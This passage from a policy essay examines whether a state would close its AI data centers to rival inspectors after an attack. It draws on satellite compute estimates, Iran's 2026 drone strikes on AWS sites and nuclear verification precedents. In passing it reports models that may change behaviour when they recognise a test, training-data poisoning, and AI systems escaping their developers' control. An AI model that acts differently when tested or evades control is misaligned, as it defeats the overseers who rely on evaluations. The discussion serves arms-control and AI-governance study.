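The high estimate of power is about twice the low one, but the high estimate of training is nearly eight times the low one. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because for that every error would have to be in the same direction. The table leaves out uncertainty about the type of chip and how many racks are full.

How much this matters depends on which training limit a rival is concerned with. Koopmanschap and Barten list several proposed international limits, including one of 10²⁵ operations and two of 10²⁷. Horinger could pass 10²⁵ in less than two weeks even on the low estimate, so a rival would hardly need a better estimate. Horinger would need between four months and nearly three years to reach 10²⁷, and that range is too wide to be much use as a warning.

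Researchers can narrow the range by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building. Some of these figures came from direct reports of the site's power capacity, which a closed host could withhold. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the researchers initially mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned what the equipment was. In a closed country, a smaller mistake of this kind might go unnoticed, and the estimate could look as solid as the American figure for Iraq's chemical stockpile did in 2002.

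### What the chips are running

Satellite images can show that a data center is probably running. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts saw water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks left by moving fan blades. Neither sign shows whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI.

Better power data would help a rival a little, since measurements of a site's power use over time may distinguish training from other work. Baker and colleagues consider this method too coarse to check rules on particular kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart also expect that telling workloads apart will be difficult when a government is trying to mislead the observer, although temporary access to the code could help by showing what known work looks like in the power data. Without the host's help, a rival would have neither the code nor good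 measurements.

Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a data center. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the size of a data center in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. VNET, which runs the site, has said that it handles requests related to training, which is useful evidence that did not come from satellite images.

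To learn more, a rival would probably need a spy, an intercepted message or access to the computers. A well-placed employee could say which model was being trained and what it was for. But one employee may know only part of the project, or may be lying, and the rival would have few independent ways to check.

### How capable the model is

Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much compute a developer has, not how capable its models are. Two developers with the same compute can produce very different results, depending on their data and methods. Further training after the main run can also make a model better at particular tasks without a new data center.

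A rival can test a released model directly and may learn more from this than from years of satellite images, but only about that model. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would miss systems that a developer or government uses privately. A dishonest developer might also recognise a test and change the model's behaviour. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so some important properties could be hard to establish even with the host's help.

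An unreleased model leaves almost no physical trace. Baker and colleagues note that stored data and algorithms take up much less space than the chips used to create them. A rival could watch a data center throughout a training run and still not know whether the run had failed, produced an ordinary chatbot or produced a system that could break into the rival's own networks. If the rival bombed the building, the developer might already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

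A rival might get the missing information through espionage. Agents or hackers could obtain test results, internal discussions, or perhaps the model itself. If they succeeded, the rival might understand the model's abilities better than inspectors who had only counted chips. But the rival couldn't rely on their success, and if they found nothing, the host could still be hiding something.

### Why a chip count goes out of date

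Even a reliable count made before the host cut off access could soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in early March 2026 and 81,000 by 18 August, after two more buildings had started running. By August, a count from March would have been about three-quarters too low. Satellites could correct much of this error, because new buildings and cooling towers are easy to see.

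Chip replacements inside an existing building are harder for a rival to track. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have about 1.7 times its present IT power but 4.5 times its present computing capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Most of the increase would therefore come from chips that do more computation per watt. A rival that monitored only the cooling equipment and kept using the old ratio of computing capacity to power would miss that part of the increase.

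The largest data centers show the same trend. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites rises by about 40% a year. If this continues, a site below the 10 MW threshold for finding one could hold more computing capacity. A 10 MW site could have about 8,400 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio and about 23,000 at the ratio projected for 2028.

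Companies may also sell old chips, move them between sites or rent capacity in another country, and Epoch AI says that AI developers' rental deals are often secret. A rival could therefore count the chips in a country accurately and still misjudge how much compute its developers can use.

Even if a rival counts the host's compute correctly, software progress changes what that compute can do. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same from year to year, but the compute needed for a dangerous AI model falls as developers find more efficient methods. If the requirement halved every year, a hypothetical rate, then two years from now 81,000 H100-equivalents could do what would take 324,000 today. Baker and colleagues conclude that no limit based on a fixed amount of compute is likely to work indefinitely.

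An attack could immediately make the baseline obsolete. The rival would see which buildings had burned and which cooling units had stopped, but not how many chips had survived or where the staff had taken them.

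## Whether an attacked AI power would close its data centers

The rival could find out how many chips had survived if the host let inspectors count them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)*, a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The proposal also calls for states to be open about their data centers.

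"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that other states would disable a project to build such a system rather than wait, because the state building it could use it to dominate its rivals or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it, because sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one.

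Under MAIM, states need to know which of a rival's projects to attack and which to leave alone. The information that persuades a rival to spare an ordinary data center can also help the rival find the dangerous work and learn how to stop it.

### Why MAIM includes transparency

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Inspections also benefit the inspected state, because a rival that can tell a dangerous project from a consumer chatbot has less reason to attack every large data center. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. They also expect states that want to build more capable AI to accept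 verification, since it lowers the risk of sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could carry out the inspection to protect the host's secrets, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. A human inspector might notice other things and leak them. The AI would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would make cheating easier to detect without exposing the host's weak points.

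Both states would have to trust the AI, however, and even a one-word verdict would tell an attacker what it most wants to know. If a state has the kind of project that rivals have threatened to sabotage, an honest report invites the attack. These inspections therefore suit a state without such a project much better than one that has it.

The argument also assumes that the state still hopes to avoid sabotage. If a rival has already attacked, the state's openness did not protect it, and it has to judge whether more openness would prevent a second attack.

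### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A government can usually see a nuclear attack coming, but it may not see a rival's AI project if the training is spread over many sites or hidden at one. Even if it does, it may misjudge how dangerous the model is. AI development also has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could advance in small steps without crossing an obvious line. And because the United States and China trust each other so little, each might be unable to confirm that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down.

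Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative strategy, in which the United States could promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its data centers, and make it hard for a rival to judge how far its AI has advanced and where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It would apply deliberate ambiguity to AI, the opposite of the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

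Two replies under the article defend MAIM. In one, someone who appears to have co-written the original paper proposes a clearer line for rivals to enforce, against using thousands of AIs to do AI research without people. The writer argues that this research would probably take months, so rivals could detect and disrupt it.

The other reply suggests that states could agree to disclose how much compute they have, where it is and what it is used for. It concedes that a state could escape MAIM by hiding its progress, dispersing its chips or threatening all-out retaliation. The writer thinks poor visibility is not yet a serious problem, because there are few leading data centers and their security is terrible.

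An attack would probably change both of those conditions, because a government that had just lost a data center would have good reason to improve security and spread its remaining chips over more sites. The reply is therefore more reassuring about a first act of sabotage than about what would follow it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf offer some evidence of how owners and governments behave after a strike. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute considered this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud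 provider, one of the companies that run the largest data centers.

AWS reported that the strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and, in some cases, led to water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Two of AWS's three groups of data centers in the UAE went offline. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed or slowed.

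Iran hit AWS in Bahrain again later in March, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or one of the three groups in the UAE. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers who had stored data only there had lost it permanently.

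Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The Iranian news agency Mehr argued that a data center serving both economic and military purposes loses its civilian immunity. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) described the strikes as part of a strategy of responding to military force with economic harm. None of these explanations involves stopping a dangerous AI project.

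### What Amazon and the host states disclosed

Amazon gave the public little information about the damage. For the first day it said only that "objects" had struck a data center and caused sparks and fire. When 404 Media was preparing *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the company did not confirm an Iranian attack and referred the reporters to its status page. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon had since acknowledged the drones.

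Soon afterwards, AWS said it would communicate "directly with affected customers" instead of posting public updates, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Three weeks later, its public page still showed an update from 3 March and did not list the new disruption in Bahrain, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). AWS published another update about two months after the first strikes, then no more until September.

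Amazon told the public less, perhaps to keep Iran from learning the extent of the damage, or perhaps to limit embarrassment or legal claims. It had never been very open, and does not normally reveal how many data centers it has. But it kept advising customers to move their work elsewhere, and eventually admitted that their data was gone.

The host governments restricted information more forcefully. After the UAE arrested several photojournalists in March, some international agencies stopped publishing their own pictures of strike damage there, according to Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026). Abu Dhabi's police said they had arrested 109 people for filming sites and posting "incorrect information", according to L'Orient Today's *Abu Dhabi police arrest over 100 for filming, posting 'misleading' info*. Amnesty International documented similar crackdowns in Bahrain,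 Kuwait and Qatar. Bahrain's Interior Ministry mentioned only a fire at "a company facility", according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

These restrictions covered all war damage, so they do not show a policy of hiding data centers in particular. The UAE's Foreign Ministry described its rules as standard practice during periods of heightened security. The Gulf states also had tourists and investors to reassure.

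The attacks may have a more lasting effect on an AI campus that the UAE is building with American companies. Officials had planned to put 5 gigawatts of data centers on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. They are now revising the plan, according to six unnamed people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are also considering building some of it underground, and two of the six said facilities for the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

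The Emiratis want the new layout mainly to protect the campus from drones and missiles, but it would also make the campus harder for outsiders to monitor. The location of the project's first phase had been kept from the public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters.

The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its own leading AI project. Amazon was renting out computers abroad and needed to keep its customers. The UAE and Bahrain had no AI inspections to suspend, and Iran was not trying to stop them from training a particular model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that a site's risks depend on who operates it, what work it does and how closely the host country's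 aims match America's. A national project would have more secrets and fewer outside customers than Amazon had in Bahrain, so it would probably disclose less after an attack, though the strikes cannot confirm this.

### Reasons to close

A declaration of AI compute could serve as a list of targets. An enemy may find a large site without one, as the Emirati campus shows, so other details are more sensitive than the address. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster of chips offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. An inspector might learn which of these had no spare, or which site had taken over the training after an attack. The attacker would struggle to get this information from a satellite image, and it would be most useful just after a strike that had only partly succeeded.

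An attacked state could also withhold access to bargain for concessions. The United States and China do not inspect each other's data centers, so neither could end inspections, but either could refuse to allow them, or refuse to say what had survived, until the attacker offered something in return. China might ask for relief from American controls on chip exports, and either country might ask for a pledge not to attack again. Iran tried something similar in 2021 when it held back camera recordings, hoping to get sanctions lifted.

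The third motive is deterrence, since a rival might hesitate to attack a country whose AI could already be dangerous. AI differs from uranium because a developer can copy a finished model to another site before an attack. Bombing the data center then destroys chips needed to run the model at scale, but not the model itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects an attacker. Suppose the attacker gains 5 by stopping an unfinished training run, but loses 10 if the developer has already finished and copied the model, because the victim can then use it to retaliate. If the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is finished, the expected payoff is (0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 10) = +2, and it strikes. At 50%, the expected payoff is (0.5 × 5) − (0.5 × 10) = −2.5, and it holds back. The expected payoff is zero when the chance is one third.

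Secrecy is dangerous for a developer while rivals think it is close to finishing, but protects it once they think it has probably finished. The same is true of a nuclear programme, but a training run may last only a few months. A rival that expects to soon lose its chance to strike has a reason to do so before it is sure what the developer is building.

Ambiguity about AI is also harder to control, because there is no agreed definition of a finished weapon. A developer may not know everything its own model can do, so it could not remove all doubt even by being honest. But a state can easily create doubt by keeping its best model private, which would not break any existing agreement.

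### Reasons to stay partly open

Closing the largest data centers would hide only some information about them, because they are already well known. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven leading sites in the United States and China, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. They put Project Rainier, Amazon's Indiana site for the AI developer Anthropic, at about 471,000 high-end processors and 751 megawatts. A government could hide later changes at such a site, but rivals would still have the earlier estimates.

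Hendrycks and colleagues expect that building the world's largest supercomputer underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They add that rivals could sabotage the project during construction. Smaller data centers, however, already operate in old mines and bunkers, and the Emirati plans suggest that the threat of attack makes a government more willing to pay for protection. Over several years, an attacked state might therefore hide much more than it could at first.

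Private owners give governments another reason for restraint. AI developers need customers who trust that the service will keep working and investors who trust that their money is safe. Some countries also need foreign chips, and suppliers can demand a lot in return. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers to get them. A supplier could also insist on knowing where the chips are. This would restrain the UAE much more than the United States, whose companies design the chips, or China, which makes some of its own.

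The Gulf projects also suggest that investors can tolerate a lot of danger. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October 2026, more than $100 billion of AI construction in the region was continuing without broad stoppages, although insurance had become much more expensive. By then, the speaker of Iran's parliament had warned governments and funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies "aiding invasions". CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* reports that in late November, Iran's security chief threatened American-owned data centers if the war resumed.

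A rival wants to know what models a developer is training and how capable they are, but customers and investors don't need that information. A bank needs to know whether its data is safe, and an investor needs to know whether a new data center will open on time. Commercial pressure could therefore keep a company fairly open about its services while its most advanced project became completely secret.

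The last argument against closing is that a rival may assume the worst about what it can't see, as American analysts did with Iraq's missing chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centers could alarm other states. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite error, in which China underestimates how far the United States has advanced and does nothing. A state that wanted to race ahead would welcome that mistake. But by attacking, the rival has shown that it takes the project seriously, so overestimation seems the greater danger.

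An attacked AI power would most likely restrict access only in part. It would probably keep serving customers and let the public see its ordinary data centers, but refuse to reveal what remained of its leading project or where the work had moved. Iran did much the same when it readmitted inspectors to the Bushehr power station but not to the bombed enrichment plants. This prediction rests on nuclear cases and commercial incentives, since no AI power is publicly known to have faced the choice.

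### Covert sabotage

All of this assumes that the victim knows about the attack, which it may not in the early stages of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centers or their power plants. At the covert stage, an insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its developer expected.

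The victim may mistake such sabotage for bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A government that does not suspect an attack has no reason to close its data centers. Poisoning the training data may also take little effort. Help Net Security cites research finding that the number of corrupted samples needed stays nearly constant regardless of the size of the data set.

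A suspicious government can mistake ordinary failures for sabotage. Suppose saboteurs interfere with 50 of 1,000 training runs. If 80% of the sabotaged runs and 20% of the other 950 disappoint, there will be 40 disappointing runs with sabotage and 190 without. Only about 17% of the 230 disappointing runs would have been sabotaged, so a government that shut out foreigners after every poor result would usually be reacting to an attack that hadn't happened.

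Even when engineers find proof of tampering, they may not know who was responsible. The government cannot then direct its response at one country, so it may restrict everyone who has had access, including foreign staff, suppliers and any inspectors. It would readily suspect the inspectors' equipment, as happened at Karaj in 2021, when Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs had hacked the IAEA's cameras. Covert sabotage could therefore lead to broader restrictions than a missile strike, even if it did much less damage.

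Keeping sabotage secret also weakens the deterrence MAIM is meant to provide. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a victim that blames its own engineers for the damage learns nothing about its rival's readiness. Revealing the sabotage strengthens the threat but gives the victim a public reason to close its data centers to inspectors.

### What the attacker loses

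If the attacked power closed its data centers to inspectors, the attacker would first lose warning of what that power did next. Satellites could show new buildings and cooling equipment, but the attacked power could start using thousands of AIs to do research inside an existing data center without any visible construction. If it had still been disclosing how it used its chips, the attacker might have noticed the change. Without those disclosures, the attacker would depend on spies, whom the attacked power would be looking for.

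The attacker would also have trouble confirming the damage. Amazon's engineers could examine its data centers, yet the company took more than six months to announce that it could not restore the Bahrain facilities. An enemy without that access would know much less. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS, but it did not disclose whether the March attacks had affected military operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Iran may therefore not know whether it achieved its stated military purpose.

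Satellite images would show only the outside of the building. In October 2026, an analyst used them to identify roof damage and later repairs at data centers in Russia linked to the technology company Yandex, Mehr reported. But an attacker could not tell from a damaged roof how many chips still worked. If it bombed a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents and knew only that between 10% and 50% had survived, its estimate of what remained would range from 8,100 to 40,500.

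A cautious attacker would plan for the higher number, which creates pressure to strike again. But a second strike on a nuclear power could be extremely dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more provocative. The attacker could end up unable to confirm that the first strike had worked or to risk another.

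### What the attacked state loses

A state that closed its data centers to inspectors would lose the ability to reassure its rival. Even if it had abandoned the project, or the project had been harmless from the start, the rival could no longer check. Ordinary data centers would also be in more danger, because transparency under MAIM is partly meant to let a rival spare the sites that only serve consumers, and a rival that cannot identify them may attack more widely.

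Trade would probably suffer, although the effect of closing is hard to separate from that of the attack. Amazon told its Gulf customers to leave because the region was unsafe, not because inspections had been refused. Closing would add to the damage if foreign customers could no longer find out who was using their data or whether the service was reliable. Allies that supplied chips, money or land might demand information the government now considered too sensitive to share, and some might take their business elsewhere.

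The rival could also close its own data centers to inspectors in return. The United States withheld information after Russia suspended New START, and an attacked AI power that relied on its rival's openness could lose it in the same way. The loss would be small at present, because neither the United States nor China is obliged to show the other much.

### What both sides lose

Both countries would find it harder to warn each other about AI accidents. If a developer lost control of a system that could break into foreign computer networks, other governments would need to know quickly. But a warning would reveal that the system was powerful and that its developer could not control it. Under MAIM, loss of control is one of the main reasons for a rival to attack, so the warning could provoke another strike.

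Wildeford and Delaney think it may be impossible to attribute attacks by AI systems that have no clear operator. After striking a data center, the attacker would expect retaliation and might mistake an accident for a deliberate cyberattack. A phone call could help correct the mistake if officials still answered. In 2025, Iran's nuclear-safety regulators stopped taking calls from the IAEA's emergency center soon after Iran was bombed. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might also end if one attacked the other's data centers, and officials would then have to guess whether a runaway AI system was a weapon.

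## Monitoring designed to survive an attack

Rivals might reduce some of these losses by agreeing, before any attack, on what would happen to monitoring after one. They could promise not to attack declared sites, settle how inspectors would return, collect less of the information that helps an attacker, or make it harder to leave the agreement. Governments have tried versions of most of these ideas with nuclear programmes, and the results show where each is likely to fail.

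### Pledges not to attack

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) traces the agreement to Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981, which made Pakistan fear a similar Indian strike. In 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such a strike by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed the agreement three years later.

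The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear fuel, with no exception for military sites. Every 1 January, and whenever something changes, each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. It does not have to say what happens there or let anyone in. Pakistan had wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India suspected that it would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave it up.

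The locations can be vague. The only public lists, from 1999, give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that each entry places a site within a circle of 3 to 6 km radius, an area of up to 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two countries gave the coordinates of a nearby town. A commander can use such coordinates to avoid an area but not to aim a missile, which largely answers the criticism that the lists would help a surprise attack.

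Mehmood also argues that each country may leave sites off its list. The text gives this reading little support, since it refers to a country's "nuclear installations and facilities" without exception. But neither country can inspect the other's sites to check its list. A week after the first exchange, a news report cited unnamed Pakistani sources who said India had omitted important sites.

The exchange continued after the fighting of 7–10 May 2025. The two governments handed over their lists on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that it was the 35th exchange in a row. This shows that both governments still think the arrangement worth keeping, but not that the lists are complete or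 that the pledge protected the sites in May. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could have protected the sites instead.

It is also uncertain whether every nuclear site escaped attack. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that the agreement survived the hostilities. In August 2026, however, India's former Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, said an Indian weapon might have hit Kirana Hills by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). The weapon, a loitering munition that circles in search of a target, had failed to find a radar near Sargodha. Khan's *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (2026) describes the hills as a site with a nuclear history, close to an air base.

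Chauhan denied that India had targeted the site, and an accident would not break a ban on actions "aimed at" causing damage. Outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had listed the site. The agreement also created no forum for the two countries to examine such an incident, although Mehmood had proposed a joint commission for such questions months before the fighting.

A pledge not to attack nuclear sites is weakest when one side wants to end the other's programme and has little to fear from retaliation. India and Pakistan can each strike the other's nuclear sites, so both gain from leaving them alone. The United States and Israel wanted to stop Iran's programme, and Iran could not threaten a comparable loss. International resolutions against attacking nuclear facilities did not stop the two countries from striking Iran's.

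The same incentive would undermine a pledge not to attack AI data centers. MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage, so its supporters could accept a pledge only for harmless sites. A developer would then be tempted to move its most dangerous work into a protected data center. The pledge would also have to cover covert sabotage, and the victim may not know who broke the agreement. Mehmood recommends that India and Pakistan add a ban on cyberattacks, but that ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

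### Procedures for a damaged site

Iran's safeguards agreement did not specify who would decide whether a bombed building was safe, or how inspectors could work during a war. Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate such details in Cairo 11 weeks after the bombing stopped.

Under the agreement, Iran would first report on the damaged sites, which Grossi told the IAEA board would "open the way" for inspections. Experts from both sides would also review the inspection methods for each facility. Putting the report first was sensible because a state can write one before anyone enters a tunnel. But Iran never sent the report, so the agreement failed at its first step.

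A protocol agreed in peacetime would at least have denied Iran the excuse that no procedure exists for wartime inspections. It could set a deadline for a first report limited to what the staff already know. It could also name independent engineers to judge the danger from radiation and unstable buildings, and fix times and routes for safe visits.

Those visits would be safe only if the attacker also agreed not to attack during them. The United States and Israel are not parties to Iran's agreement with the agency, so they would have to make a separate promise. An attacker that wants inspectors to find the uranium has some reason to promise this, but it also has a reason to refuse, since a pause gives the other side time to move whatever survived.

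In its November 2026 report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency thought these "incremental steps" could lead to normal safeguards and build enough confidence for a wider agreement. A small step requires Iran to give up little, and lets it see whether the agency protects the information and whether Iran's enemies respond with restraint.

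Iran had already tried similar gradual steps between the two wars, without committing itself to a sequence. Those steps never reached the bombed facilities, so they recovered only the information that Iran was least reluctant to give up.

Iran has good reason to stop before the last step, because the uranium is its best bargaining chip and the most likely target of another strike. Pairing each step with a concession might help. For example, the United States could suspend strikes in return for a written account of the uranium, and lift a specific sanction once inspectors had measured it. But each government would be tempted to delay its step while demanding the other's, as North Korea and its partners did over reactors and inspections in the 1990s.

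### Checking compliance while revealing less

Inspectors do not always need to enter a site. The 1987 American–Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles let them monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not go inside the vehicles or the factories.

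This worked because a missile is large and has to leave by road. A significant quantity of Iran's most enriched uranium weighs only about 42 kg, and a finished AI model can be sent over a cable. Inspectors at the gate of a data center could count chip deliveries but would learn little about what the chips had produced. Scher and colleagues think measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside could provide some clues. For reasonable assurance, they would add some combination of cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors in the building.

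Nuclear inspectors already have equipment that keeps recording while they are away. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote. A *tamper-evident* device shows whether somebody has interfered with it, so inspectors who return after a gap know whether they can trust the recording.

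The cameras at Karaj, which saboteurs damaged and Iran then removed, show the limits of designing monitoring to survive an attack. A tamper-evident seal cannot stop a government from taking a camera down, and a government with something to hide will prefer a suspicious gap to a clear recording. Cameras could send their data abroad continuously, which would save the recordings up to the moment of an attack. A state at war would probably object that its enemy might intercept the signal.

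### Data held by someone else

A neutral government could have held encrypted copies of the camera recordings that Iran withheld in 2021 and released them on terms both sides had accepted beforehand. Iran would still have had to trust that government not to break the encryption or hand the copies to the United States.

Cryptography could let Iran hand over even less. Iran could list the location and contents of every uranium container in a file, add a long random number, and run the file through a standard formula that produces a short code. It would give the agency only the code, which reveals nothing useful about the containers. Changing even one entry would change the code, so if Iran disclosed the file years later, inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it since.

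The code would prevent Iran from changing its account to fit what inspectors found. It would not show that the list was true when Iran wrote it, so inspectors would still have to compare the list with the uranium and other evidence. The technique is routine in computing, but Iran's safeguards agreement does not require it. It poses little risk to an honest government, but one that might later want to change its account has a reason to refuse.

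The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposite approach to sharing data. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, a central technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, including inspection results, without filtering it, so neither power would have to trust the body's judgement. But if one of them bombed the other's data center, the attacker would be entitled to the inspectors' latest data on the surviving chips. This is a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off, and the victim would probably stop supplying the data.

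### What exists for AI chips

| Measure | Nuclear programmes and missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | In routine use | Technically available, but no treaty requires them |
| Checks at the gate | Used at former missile factories | Possible, but reveal little about the work inside |
| Approximate site locations | Used by India and Pakistan in 1999 | Possible, but large sites are visible anyway |
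| Devices that report or limit use | Sensors in use | Proposed for chips, and not yet secure enough |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring technology. Until that technology improves, their draft would require either continuous monitoring on site or switching the chips off. If the technical body decides it cannot verify how an owner is using some chips, the owner must power them down, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off.

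Even a short gap in monitoring could be long enough for a training run above 10²⁴ operations, which this draft bans. A data center the size of Horinger could reach that limit in about eight hours on the earlier middle estimate, or a day on the low one. A run just above the limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, since DeepSeek-R1, which is already public, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But a state that shut out inspectors for a month could go far beyond the limit.

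The rule therefore makes sense, but an attack could prevent anyone from checking that the owner had obeyed it. The draft also allows for chips with a device that lets the treaty's governing council disable them remotely, which would work without inspectors if the device were secure. But a government would hardly want its rival to have any influence over the device during a war, because the rival could use it to disable the chips that the bombs had missed. The government would therefore have a strong incentive to hide some chips that lack the device.

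A simpler restriction is to connect chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does, so chips linked this way can do little large-scale training. The cables would still limit training after inspectors left, but only until the owner replaced them.

### Notice periods

A notice period gives other states time to respond before a withdrawing member is free of its obligations. The NPT requires three months' notice. The proposals for AI treaties range from four months to a year, partly because the notice is meant to serve different purposes.

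Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the compute used in training. He imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could be free to compete by the time the data center was finished. According to Finke, this notice period would be shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that researchers examined.

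*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes six months' notice of withdrawal and, like the NPT, requires the departing state to explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, to allow time to make sure that the state cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. The shorter period makes leaving easier for a state that fears being overtaken, while the longer one protects the countries that remain.

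A state that has just been attacked may not wait for either. North Korea gave one day's notice of its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, although it had not been attacked. Iran and Syria stayed in the NPT, and Russia suspended New START without withdrawing, so a longer notice period would not have changed what those three countries withheld.

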